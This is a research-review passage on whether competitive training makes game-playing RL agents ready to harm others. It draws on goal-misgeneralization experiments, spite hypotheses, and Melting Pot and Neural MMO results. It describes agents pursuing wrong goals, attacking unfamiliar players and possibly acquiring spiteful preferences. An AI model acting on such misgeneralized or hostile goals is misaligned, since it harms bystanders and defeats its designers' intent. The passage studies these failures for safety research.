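The researchers trained 30 pairs of chasers with SRPO and 30 with a standard method, each for about 30 million interactions with the game. They then tested every combination of agents, including mixed pairs from the two methods, for 100 matches each. As noted earlier, the cautious chasers coped much better than the standard ones with an unfamiliar partner or runner but scored slightly lower in training. In a simple cooking game, though, where free-riding was also common, the cautious agents scored higher even in training.

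The kind of variety clearly mattered. Making everyone's actions more random during training also exposes an agent to more varied behaviour. This had helped agents cooperate with strangers in the card game Hanabi, but it didn't produce robust chasers in Tag. Training with partners that make random mistakes apparently doesn't prepare an agent well for a partner that leaves it to do all the work.

The chasers' success against an unfamiliar runner does not fit easily with the argument that variety in training produces general skill, because only their partner had varied in training, while the runner had stayed the same. A likely explanation is that two chasers who both do their share can cope with many kinds of runner. If so, useful variety in one part of the game can help an agent handle changes in another.

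### How far the tests went beyond training

If every failure to transfer is blamed on too little variety in training, no experiment could refute this view. It is testable only if researchers can specify in advance what varied in training and then compare that with what changed in the test.

| Experiment | What varied in training | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| McKee and colleagues | Maps, or co-players | Maps held back from training |
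| *MAESTRO*, in LaserTag | Size, walls and starting positions; past versions of the agent | Hand-designed maps; opponents from other training methods |
| Qiu and colleagues | The skill of the other players | Players with a fixed preference |
| *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, in Tag | How well the partner cooperates | Partners from other training runs; a different runner |

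The LaserTag maps had new designs but the same kinds of walls, and the agent had the same narrow view, five actions and reward for a tag. The opponents came from other training methods, but they had also learned this game and had the same goal. The partners in Tag were similarly close to those the chasers had practised with. Success in these tests shows that agents can handle new combinations of familiar elements.

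Two of the tests went further. The runner in Tag had never varied during training, and Qiu and colleagues varied the other players' performance but not their goals. An agent that has practised with weak and strong players could still be unprepared for a strong player that always gives way. The method helped anyway, which is some evidence for general skill, although a few of the weak players in its memory may have happened to behave similarly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that storing policies by type of behaviour might work better than storing them by score.

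Even so, varied training within a game doesn't guarantee success against new strategies in that game. Kim and colleagues trained simulated armies under several conditions, but the armies still lost most of their battles under new conditions.

The mathematical guarantee for the joint choice of map and opponent has similar limits. *MAESTRO* proves that if training settles into an equilibrium, the agent plays a best response to the hardest mixture of maps and opponents that the method can find. The proof doesn't show that training will settle, and it covers only maps that the generator can produce, which would exclude a map with doors or moving walls, for example.

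Strong average results can also hide particular weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a search for such weaknesses in TiZero, an agent trained to play video-game football. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells, moves the ball around and keeps the situations in which TiZero does worst compared with other policies. One weakness it found involves the offside rule.

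### What a better score can mean for attacks

All of these experiments measure skill by score, and a better score may come with more attacks, fewer attacks or the same number. For example, in the version of laser tag with a penalty for being hit, an agent that tags its rival in 60 of 100 matches and gets tagged in the other 40 has an average score of 0.2. An agent that tags its rival in 20 matches, never gets tagged and hides until time runs out in the other 80 has the same average. A training method could therefore improve an agent's results against strangers by teaching it to aim better, to attack more often or to stay out of sight.

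In Tag, the improvement probably involved more chasing, because the cautious agents put in more effort where the others had relied on their partners. But they were still chasing a runner worth a point, so the extra effort doesn't suggest that they would chase anyone else.

Counting shots wouldn't settle the matter in the Melting Pot games either. In Chicken, a player fires a beam to start an encounter, and the resources it has collected determine whether it exploits the other player or gives way, so an agent that fires often may be exploiting others or cooperating with them. If a player who used to give way starts to exploit players who always give way, its payoff rises from 3 to 5 and theirs falls from 3 to 2, even if it fires as often as before.

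## The view that competitive training produces a general readiness to harm

The most worrying view of learned aggression is that competitive training makes an agent generally ready to harm others. It is based on the idea that an agent that has only met rivals it earns points for defeating has never had to learn whom not to harm.

### Two rules that earn the same reward

An agent could learn either "attack when attacking earns points" or "attack whoever is near" from laser tag. In a hypothetical example, the agent meets 10 rivals in training and gains 1 point for each tag. In the test, it meets 10 peaceful neighbours and loses 1 point for each one it tags but gains 1 point for each one it leaves alone.

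| Rule | Score in training, with 10 rivals | Score in the test, with 10 peaceful neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Attack when it pays | +10 | +10 |
| Attack whoever is near | +10 | −10 |

The reward in training gave no grounds for preferring either rule, although their scores in the test are 20 points apart.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem that two versions of a network may do equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and on its *inductive biases*, the kinds of rule it learns most easily.

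An agent could score the same 10 points in training by attacking whoever is near or by attacking only what resembles its training rivals. The first rule looks easier than telling peaceful players from hostile ones, because the agent only has to detect a player and has never practised making that distinction. But an agent that learned the second rule would spare neighbours who look different from its rivals. Indiscriminate attacks are therefore possible, but not necessarily likely.

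### The agent that ran past the coin

In 2021, Langosco and colleagues were the first to show experimentally that this kind of ambiguity can lead an agent to pursue the wrong target. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. A program generated the levels, but in training it always placed the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Go to the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward.

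Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

The success rate alone would not have shown this. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59.13% of levels when tested. A program that only ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, by bumping into it. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A test of attacks on bystanders needs a similar baseline, because an agent that fires at random will hit some of them.

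The CoinRun agent kept its skill and pursued the wrong target, as an agent that hunted bystanders would. But its target was the end of a level, and running there harmed nobody. The experiment is evidence that ambiguous training matters, but not that a readiness to attack carries over.

One objection is that real games are less ambiguous than the example with 10 rivals, because in many of them indiscriminate attacks can reduce an agent's reward during training. The beam may take several steps to recharge, chasing takes time away from collecting apples, and the other player may shoot back.

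A small amount of such evidence can have a large effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue the coin in the test. In the invented laser-tag game, 2% would be 20 peaceful players in every 1,000 the agent meets. Attacking selectively would earn 1,000 points, and attacking everyone would earn 980 − 20 = 960. This 4% difference might be enough for training to favour the selective rule.

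But not every exception helps as much. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner. These agents still relied on the corner unless the region was quite large, probably because heading there brought them close to the cheese.

The drawbacks of attacking in ordinary games may be weak exceptions of this sort. An agent with a slow beam learns not to shoot at players it will miss, but it could still shoot everyone it can hit. Retaliation could even make matters worse, because it makes harmless players safer to attack than dangerous ones. An agent would most reliably learn to spare harmless players if it met some in training and did better by leaving them alone.

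### Behaviour that continues after it stops being useful

The CoinRun agent wrongly learned to head for a place. In other experiments, agents kept taking an action that had been useful in training after it stopped being useful, which is closer to what might happen with attacks.

In Keys and Chests, another game that Langosco and colleagues used, an agent scores by opening chests, each of which uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test mazes reversed that ratio, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the match trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

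Tagging in the apple-gathering games has a similar role to the keys, since it helps only by getting a rival out of the way. An agent might therefore learn to tag rivals as though tagging were the goal, and keep doing so in a game with more than enough apples for everyone. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn such intermediate targets because these targets occur more often than the reward and so are easier to learn from.

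Shah and colleagues describe Monster Gridworld, in which an agent gets 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which earn no points. If a monster runs into an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

One agent trained in matches of only 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test matches, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. It adjusted somewhat, but still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step matches. The time lost collecting shields was evidently too small a penalty to teach it when they were useless. An agent trained in 100-step matches didn't have this problem, because it had experienced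 a world without monsters.

An agent can also misjudge another player in this way. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, gaining points for correct visits and losing them for wrong ones. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its observations included the points it had just received, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake.

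This result shows that negative rewards during a match don't necessarily change an agent's behaviour. If training never required the agent to switch strategy when penalised, it may keep tagging bystanders in the test even though it loses a point for each one.

These cases don't show how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues found the partner example in an existing system, but they acknowledge that many of their other examples were "deliberately designed" to show this failure. None of the agents in these experiments learned to attack other players as an end in itself.

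### Whether the old target survives further training

Earlier studies showed that agents can pursue the wrong target, and more recent work examines which target they will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. The objects differed in shape and colour, such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents had the same goal object throughout training, and others had one and then another.

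Brown and Young then gave each agent mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 276 pairs included colours and shapes that the agent had never seen. For each agent, they tried to find a score for every object that would explain its choices:

P(the agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, for example, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had not used to calculate them. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although training had not required this.

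The agents trained in two stages are the most relevant to aggression. After the second stage, they still valued features of the first goal that the second goal lacked. If agents trained to fight behave similarly, one that learns laser tag and then trains in a peaceful game may keep some of its readiness to attack. When the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new features. By analogy, an agent that has learned to shoot at all players may be slow to learn that only the red ones are now worth shooting.

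It is hard to guess which features an agent will respond to. Brown and Young's agents usually responded more to shape than to colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Whether an agent trained to fight attacks a new co-player could depend on similar details of how the game draws its players. But Brown and Young's mazes contained no other players, so their results don't show that readiness to attack persists in the same way.

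The training method also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training to maximise an agent's average return with training to minimise its worst regret, or shortfall from the best possible return. It shows that an agent can come close to the highest average return while pursuing the wrong goal, but not if its worst expected regret is close to the minimum.

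In the invented example, an agent that attacks everyone has a regret of 10 − (−10) = 20 among peaceful neighbours. If such neighbours are rare, they hardly affect its average return, but a method that selects for high regret would keep choosing matches with them, provided its level generator can produce peaceful players. In grid-world experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, but they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for.

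### The hypothesis that competition selects for spite

The argument so far is that training may fail to rule out indiscriminate attacks. Some researchers on conflict between AI systems make the stronger claim that competition could favour hostile preferences. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives human evolution as a precedent, and describes it as plausible that evolution favoured traits such as vengefulness, aggression and spitefulness towards outsiders.

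One way competitive training might produce a general readiness to harm is by rewarding agents for doing better than others. In an invented example, an agent collects 10 apples and its rival collects 9 if they leave each other alone. If the agent spends part of its time hunting the rival, it collects 8 and the rival collects 4. An agent rewarded for its own apples does better by leaving the rival alone. But if the reward is the agent's lead over its rival, leaving the rival alone gives a reward of 1 and hunting gives a reward of 4, even though the agent collects fewer apples.

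The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes the same incentive in tournaments between computer programs. If prizes depend on rank, a participant can gain from another's failure.

An agent that hunts to increase its lead is only following its reward. It would be spiteful if it kept hunting when its reward depended only on its own apples. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define agents as spiteful if "they are intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences" under at least some conditions. They argue that competitive training could produce a spiteful preference because it is a "direct proxy" for a high score. For example, in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent that wants its rival to do badly will behave much like one that wants to win.

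Macé and colleagues also suggest that spite could work as a threat, because others may give way if they expect an agent to fight even when fighting would badly hurt it. This depends on the other players recognising the agent's preferences. Macé and colleagues note that in evolutionary models, preferences about other agents' success don't spread if nobody can observe them. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* also points out that models in which evolution favours a desire to harm others usually restrict the strategies available to the agents, and that the result can fail without that restriction.

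Their example of excessive punishment seems more relevant to a change of co-players. Two agents in an apple game might settle into a truce because each would attack the other for ever after a single theft. While the truce holds, both agents look entirely peaceful, so training doesn't correct the severity of the punishment. If a newcomer then takes an apple by accident, either agent would attack it for the rest of the match.

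None of this shows that spite actually arises. Macé and colleagues say they still need information about "how conducive to spite AI training might be by default". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* likewise says it is largely unknown whether rewards for relative performance make agents more prone to conflict. Human behaviour doesn't clearly support the broadest version of the hypothesis either. According to Macé and colleagues, a general preference for doing others serious harm is rare in people, whereas a desire to punish wrongdoers is universal. If the comparison with evolution holds, we should expect fighters to retaliate too harshly more often than they attack at random.

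Small game-playing networks may also be too simple to be spiteful. Spite involves wanting to frustrate another player's preferences, which requires some internal representation of what that player wants. A laser-tag network could do well just by recognising a shape and firing at it. Macé and colleagues say they would have less reason to continue this work if networks did not learn such representations even after extensive training with other agents.

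If an agent has no concept of harm, its aggression would spread less widely, but it may still hit a harmless player in another game where similar graphics show a shape it has learned to fire at. It would have no reason to start blocking doors or stealing apples, because nothing in its network connects those actions with firing a beam. The objection is weaker for language models, which are trained on text about many forms of harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* now focuses on how spitefulness and sadism emerge in them.

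### Habits and goals

An agent that continues to attack may have a goal of harming others, or it may have a habit of firing when a player appears in front of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Measurement Research Agenda* attributes a goal to a system only if, across a wide range of situations, including some that differ from training, the system chooses actions it believes will make a certain outcome more likely. Firing at players in one new game would not be enough to show that an agent has a goal of harming others.

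Shah and colleagues use a less demanding definition, on which an agent has a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there looks like a good attempt to achieve it, whether or not the network contains anything like a desire. An agent could then have the goal of tagging bystanders in one game but not in another.

The network may not even have a single target. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the actor had shared the critic's target, the agent would have stopped at the wall, but it ran straight through all 114 times it got there.

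Whether an agent shoots a bystander out of habit or in pursuit of a goal is important for predicting what it will do next, though it makes little difference to the bystander. An agent acting out of habit should attack less when the bystander is out of sight, whereas one with the goal of tagging bystanders should go looking for them and take a new route if a wall blocks the usual one.

Langosco and colleagues propose a mathematical way to make this distinction. They compare how likely an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how likely it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule with no aim. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading reliably for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, and they say the method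 doesn't naturally fit systems with several agents.

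## Evidence from new opponents and teammates

Lanctot and colleagues' laser-tag agents made far fewer tags with unfamiliar partners than with the partners they had trained with. Two later projects have tested trained agents with unfamiliar players on a much larger scale. Melting Pot, a suite of tests from the AI company DeepMind, puts agents into a game they have trained on with players they have not trained with. In public competitions, researchers' teams of agents fight each other in Neural MMO, a survival game that Joseph Suarez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Both projects mainly record scores, so they provide better evidence of how well agents fight than of how readily they attack.

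### Melting Pot's tests with strangers

Designing a new test for a game-playing agent can take as much work as designing a new computer game. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues avoided much of this work by keeping the game and changing the players. Other players are part of the problem an agent has to solve, and reinforcement learning can produce new ones automatically. Each test in Melting Pot, or *scenario*, therefore has two parts:

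substrate + background population = scenario

The *substrate* is the game world without its players, meaning its map, objects and rules. The agents under test, called the *focal population*, can practise on the substrate for as long as their developers like. They first meet the *background population*, a separate set of players, during the test, when they can no longer learn.

In *resident* mode, the focal agents outnumber the background players. For example, eight agents used to dividing a map among themselves might face one newcomer that keeps invading. In *visitor* mode, the background players outnumber the focal agents, and a lone focal agent may encounter habits it has never seen. Some combat scenarios instead put four focal agents against four background players.

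The main result is the *focal per-capita return*, the average reward of the agents under test:

focal return = (1/m) Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

The sum runs over all players. E[Rᵢ] is player i's average total reward per match, cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, and m is the number of focal players. If three focal agents earn 10, 12 and 2 points and a background player earns 20, the focal return is (10 + 12 + 2) / 3 = 8, because the background player's points don't count.

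The test draws each focal player independently from the trained agents, so a team can't rely on a fixed division of labour. If a quarter of the agents had learned to guard the base and the rest to attack, about 32% of four-player teams would have no guard, since (3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32.

Returns from different games aren't comparable, because a good match may be worth 5 points in one game and 500 in another. Leibo and colleagues therefore rescale the returns within each scenario:

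score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

The lowest and highest returns are those of the worst and best agents tried in that scenario. The worst is usually an agent that chooses its actions at random, and the best is usually the *exploiter*, which trains directly on the scenario for up to a billion steps, against the players that the focal agents have never met.

Leibo and colleagues trained many of the background players with rewards, such as a point for every hit, that bring out a particular behaviour. For more complicated behaviour, they wrote short programs that switch between several learned skills. They then tested each candidate in 10 to 30 matches with other players, some unfamiliar to it, and rejected any that didn't behave as intended.

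### The combat games

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded the suite from 21 substrates to more than 50, with over 250 scenarios. Most of the games are not about fighting. The main combat games are these:

| Game | Players | What earns reward | What an attack does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintball: King of the Hill | Two teams of four | Controlling the centre of the map | Lowers an opponent's health until it leaves the game for a while |
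| Paintball: Capture the Flag | Two teams of four | Bringing the other team's flag to one's own base | The same |
| Predator-Prey | Predators and prey | Eating prey, for predators; eating apples and acorns, for prey | Removes the victim for 200 steps |
| Territory | Five or nine individuals | Painting walls in one's own colour | Can remove the victim for the rest of the match |

In both Paintball games, players use the same beam to shoot opponents and to paint the floor. A player standing on its own team's colour can have up to 3 units of health, but one standing on the opposing team's colour drops to 1. Players can't cross the other team's paint, so positioning can matter as much as aim. The beam doesn't affect teammates, so training gives an agent little reason to avoid firing at them.

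In Predator-Prey, prey can protect each other by staying close together, since a predator can't eat its target when the prey nearby outnumber the predators. Acorns are worth 18 times as much as apples, but a player can't move while eating an acorn. Predators can also eat each other, which earns them nothing directly but removes a competitor. On one map, though, this can help prey escape, because fewer predators are left to guard the exit.

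Hitting a neighbour in Territory brings no direct reward, but once the neighbour is gone, others can claim its walls, so an attack can still benefit the attacker. In one version, Territory: Rooms, every player starts in a separate room and could stay there. Breaking into another room permanently destroys part of the wall, and a player that leaves to invade makes its own room easier to invade.

In King of the Hill, Leibo and colleagues trained one set of background players with points only for eliminating opponents while their own team controlled the centre. These players learned to wait in the other team's base and shoot its members as they returned to the game, a tactic called *spawn camping*. The best reply is to slip past them and run for the centre, which forces them to come back and defend it.

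### King of the Hill: a new team and new teammates

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. The table gives the returns in King of the Hill for two of them, along with the random agent and the exploiter. OPRE's results were close to A3C's. A return of −990 in a match of 1,000 steps means the other team controlled the centre for almost the whole match.

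| Scenario | A3C | V-MPO | Random | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own team against ordinary V-MPO players | −969.5 | −3.2 | −990.4 | −990.4 |
| Own team against A3C players trained to eliminate opponents | −895.0 | 627.8 | −990.6 | −991.1 |
| Own team against spawn campers | −976.5 | −155.9 | −990.6 | −990.6 |
| One agent joining ordinary V-MPO players | −535.4 | −55.4 | −603.8 | −607.9 |
| One agent joining A3C players trained to eliminate opponents | −44.6 | 402.4 | −144.8 | −105.6 |
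| One agent joining spawn campers | −598.7 | −38.9 | −652.5 | −661.4 |

The V-MPO agents coped well with unfamiliar opponents. Their near-draw with other V-MPO players is the least informative result, because the two teams had trained in the same way and were strangers to each other, so their returns should average about zero even if both played much worse than usual. The result against the spawn campers is more informative: the V-MPO agents lost but kept the match fairly close, whereas the A3C agents hardly ever controlled the centre.

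The lower half of the table shows roughly how an unfamiliar teammate affects a team's return. If both teams came entirely from the same background population, the average return would be about zero. Replacing one member of a V-MPO team with a random agent lowered it to −603.8, but replacing one with an unfamiliar V-MPO agent lowered it only to −55.4. Replacing one member of an A3C team with an unfamiliar V-MPO agent raised the return to 402.4. So the newcomer could be useful without its old teammates, which fits the view that agents can learn general fighting skill, at least within one game.

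The evidence is limited because the table describes one training run per algorithm. V-MPO's advantage may also have had little to do with how well it learns to fight. Only V-MPO had PopArt, a component that helps an agent learn when rewards vary greatly in size. Agapiou and colleagues later gave all three algorithms PopArt. A slightly modified version of A3C then had the highest average score across the suite, and they consider PopArt the most likely reason for V-MPO's earlier lead.

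The exploiter did no better than random play in most of the King of the Hill scenarios, even though it alone had practised with these opponents. It was an A3C agent, and ordinary A3C agents did at least slightly better in all six. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the background players were too strong for a beginner, which would lose constantly and rarely find out what works. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponents are about equally strong. The argument for narrow tactics assumes that an agent learns a good reply to whoever it trains against, which doesn't always happen.

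The exploiter's failure also distorts the rescaled scores. V-MPO's return of −155.9 against the spawn campers is the highest in that scenario, so it is rescaled to 1, although the team lost. In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues found the same problem in three of the four King of the Hill scenarios, where the exploiter did no better than the random agent. They warn that this inflates other agents' scores. A very low score for the random agent can have a similar effect. In Coins, a game about cooperation, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent got a high score, although none had learned to cooperate.

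### What a near-random score can mean

In Capture the Flag, the 2021 agents lost to unfamiliar teams by 12 to 15 points on average, while the exploiter lost by only 2 or 3. When one of these agents joined a team of unfamiliar teammates, its team lost by about 4 points, but the exploiter's team won by more than 5. In the 2022 tests, the agents still scored very close to random.

The agents may never have learned the game, which would explain why these results look like a complete failure of transfer. Agapiou and colleagues note that randomly moving players rarely capture a flag, so an untrained agent gets almost no reward to learn from. They suggest extra rewards to get training started, such as 1 point for hitting an opponent and 5 for picking up the flag. They trained the background players with these rewards, so an agent trained without the extra rewards would face opponents that had received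 much more help.

In Capture the Flag, one team gains what the other loses, so the average return of all players is always zero, whether they play expertly or at random. The training curves for this game therefore can't show whether the agents learned anything. The number of flags captured per match could, as could matches between trained agents and their untrained versions.

A near-random score can also come from an agent that plays sensibly. Running with Scissors, another Melting Pot game, is based on rock, paper, scissors. Two players collect objects that stand for the three choices, and one of them fires a beam to start the contest. Against an opponent that always chose rock, A3C and V-MPO agents had average returns of −0.01 and 0.01, while the exploiter had 0.39. But an agent that picks each option a third of the time gets

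(1/3) × 0 + (1/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−1) = 0

against rock, and it gets the same against any other opponent. This is the safest way to play, because nobody can take advantage of it. The agents may have learned to play safe in this way and then failed to notice that their new opponent was easy to beat. Or they may have learned very little. Their returns are consistent with both explanations.

### Aggressive strangers in Territory

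All players can do well at the same time in Territory, so it doesn't have the problem of a training score that is always zero. The clearest drop occurred in Territory: Rooms, where the background players were aggressive.

| Algorithm | With the group from training | Eight agents joined by one aggressor | One agent among eight aggressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 236.3 | 186.4 | 27.3 |
| OPRE | 220.3 | 158.0 | 6.2 |
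| V-MPO | 54.4 | 128.0 | 5.7 |

An A3C agent placed among aggressors earned 88% less than it did with its own group. The exploiter earned 273.4 there, so it was possible to do better. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a visitor can do well by staying on guard and then taking over territory when its neighbours have eliminated each other. The V-MPO agents did better with an aggressor present than without one, and it isn't clear why. They may already have been fighting among themselves.

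Playing with unfamiliar agents doesn't seem to be enough to cause such a drop. In Territory: Open, the 2021 background players claimed many walls but rarely fired. A lone A3C agent earned 60.4 among eight of them, about the same as the exploiter's 60.5, and a lone V-MPO agent earned 94.2. The difference in Territory: Rooms probably came from the attacks.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that, in the scenario with one aggressor, agents that have settled into a peaceful division of the map may forget how to defend themselves. If so, fighting skill can fade within a single game when agents don't use it. Alternatively, the agents may never have learned to defend themselves well. Testing copies of the agents saved earlier in training would help decide between these explanations.

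Leibo and colleagues also tested whether any agents did well only because their neighbours were more peaceful. They filled the game with copies of one agent. A very aggressive agent should score poorly in this test. In Territory: Rooms, A3C agents scored 230.2 among copies of themselves, compared with 236.3 in their usual group. In Territory: Open, they scored 63.0, compared with 77.3. These results show little sign that a few aggressive agents were exploiting the others.

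The aggressors earned no special reward for hitting anyone. According to Agapiou and colleagues, they became aggressive because they had trained alongside other players that did earn extra points for it. Those players were absent from the test scenarios, but the aggressors still often invaded their new neighbours' territory and claimed their walls. In this case, their learned readiness to attack apparently carried over to unfamiliar players.

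This only describes how the background players behave, without giving the number of attacks per meeting before or after the switch to new co-players. Invading a neighbour can also benefit the invader in Territory, so the aggressors may have been attacking for gain. A stronger test would place them among neighbours that always defend themselves successfully, so that invading could only lose territory, and count how often the aggressors still attacked.

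### Cooperative agents among defectors

Agents can also keep peaceful habits with new players, even when this lowers their scores. Leibo and colleagues trained some groups on *shared reward*, where each agent received the group's average earnings. These agents learned to cooperate, and some then played with others that had not.

One example is Melting Pot's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players that cooperate get 3 points each, and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 4 points and the other gets nothing. The player with the lower payoff also leaves the game for 200 steps, so a cooperator that meets a defector cannot meet other players during that time. In the test, six trained agents played with two unfamiliar defectors.

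| Algorithm | Reward in training | With the group from training | With two defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | Own | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| A3C | Shared | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| OPRE | Own | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| OPRE | Shared | 22.8 | 6.6 |
| V-MPO | Own | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| V-MPO | Shared | 18.6 | 6.2 |

The agents trained on shared reward earned between two and a half and just over three times as much as the selfish ones when they played among themselves. Two defectors were enough to remove the whole advantage. Leibo and colleagues attribute similar losses in other games to these agents having learned only how to cooperate, which let defectors exploit them.

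The selfish agents had mostly learned to defect, and this behaviour also carried over to new players. A single A3C agent among seven unfamiliar players that always cooperated earned 30.9, more than four times its return with its own group. Defecting is the most profitable choice among cooperators, so the agent may have been responding to its new neighbours or repeating what it had already learned. The shared-reward agents show habit more clearly, because they cooperated with defectors even though it lost them points.

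The size of the problem depends on which unfamiliar players the agents meet and on the rules. In the 2022 version, both players leave the game after each encounter and the scenarios are different. Agents trained on shared reward did best overall there in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, but did worse than selfish agents on average across the whole suite. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that a successful agent would need to balance self-interest and concern for others according to circumstances.

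None of these tests changes the game, because a policy trained on one Melting Pot substrate can't run on another. An agent that does well against strangers in King of the Hill might do badly in Predator-Prey. The tests also use maps the agent already knows. The Neural MMO competitions are more demanding in this respect because every match uses a newly generated map, although the rules stay the same.

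### The Neural MMO competitions

*Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a Neural MMO competition held at IJCAI 2022, an AI conference. In each match, 16 teams of eight agents spent 1,024 steps on a map of 128 × 128 squares. The agents had to find food and water, and could attack each other and characters controlled by the game.

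Teams earned points for four tasks: exploring the map, improving their skills, acquiring equipment and defeating other players. The hardest level of each task was worth 21 points, for a maximum of 84. To reach that level in combat, one member of the team had to defeat six players. Further fighting earned the team no more points, and a team could earn up to 63 points without defeating anyone.

The competition had two tracks. In one, an entry played against 15 teams supplied by the organisers, which got stronger over three stages:

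1. The teams in stage 1 followed hand-written rules. One type attacked anyone nearby, another collected food and water and fled from fights, and a third moved at random.
2. The teams in stage 2 consisted of trained agents that each acted on their own observations.
3. In stage 3, a single network controlled all eight members of a team. It had trained in matches against 15 copies of itself.

In the other track, each entry played about 1,000 matches against 15 other entries, chosen at random. Chen and colleagues ranked the entries with TrueSkill, a rating system designed to measure relative strength. They didn't use average score because an entry can get a high average by crushing weak opponents and still lose to strong ones.

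Of the 110 teams that signed up, 48 got through the first stage. Twenty won at least some matches in stage 2, and seven in stage 3, where six were clearly better than the organisers' teams. But the opponents weren't always unfamiliar. The code for the stage 1 teams was public, and entrants could look at replays and resubmit as often as they liked. They made 1,679 submissions in total. The results therefore reflect the developers' persistence as well as their agents' ability to handle something new.

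The matches between entries are a better test. Chen and colleagues report that some entries ranked high in the first two stages but did worse against other entries, which the paper interprets as a sign of overfitting. Both tracks use newly generated maps, so unfamiliar terrain is unlikely to be the reason. The best entries were more robust, and in the last round against other entries, the top five scored about as well as the top five had against the strongest built-in teams.

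The winning entry, passerby, also explored much more of the map when its opponents were weak. This is hard to explain if the agent had just memorised a fixed routine, but the tactics view doesn't rule it out, because an agent can learn several responses in training and choose between them.

### A harder competition with more fighting

A second competition the same year, at the NeurIPS conference, gave fighting a larger role. The main goal was to survive as long as possible (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023, *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*). The team that lasted longest got 10 points, the next got 6, and the points fell to zero for the lowest-placed teams. A team also got half a point each time it struck the final blow against another team's agent. A damaging fog closed in from the edge of the map, which made it hard to avoid other teams indefinitely.

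These rules could make aggression very valuable. A team that survived longest and struck five final blows would get 10 + 5 × 0.5 = 12.5 points. A team that came second but struck 14 would get 6 + 14 × 0.5 = 13. Unlike the earlier competition, this one did not limit how many victories could earn points.

In this competition, 22 entrants won all ten of their matches against the hand-written teams in the first stage. Only three did so against the trained teams in the second stage. In the earlier competition, 21 did so in the first stage and nine in the second. An entry called Vanilla did well in the first stage but badly in the second and against other entries. Liu and colleagues attribute this to weak generalisation.

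That may be right, but the opponents in the second stage were also stronger. An agent of modest general skill would beat weak teams and lose to strong ones, even if it was equally prepared for both. The first stage could also hardly separate good entrants from very good ones, since 22 of them had perfect records. With only ten matches, an entry that wins 90% of the time has a 35% chance of winning them all, and entrants could submit repeatedly. Showing that Vanilla's skill was narrow would require new opponents no stronger than the old ones.

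Hand-written entries had a similar problem. They were quick to develop and did well at first but later fell behind the trained ones, and Liu and colleagues describe them as too closely adapted to the built-in opponents. One of the entries that learned by imitation came fifth. The recorded matches available for such entries came from a trained agent, so an agent can apparently learn useful fighting skills by copying another agent.

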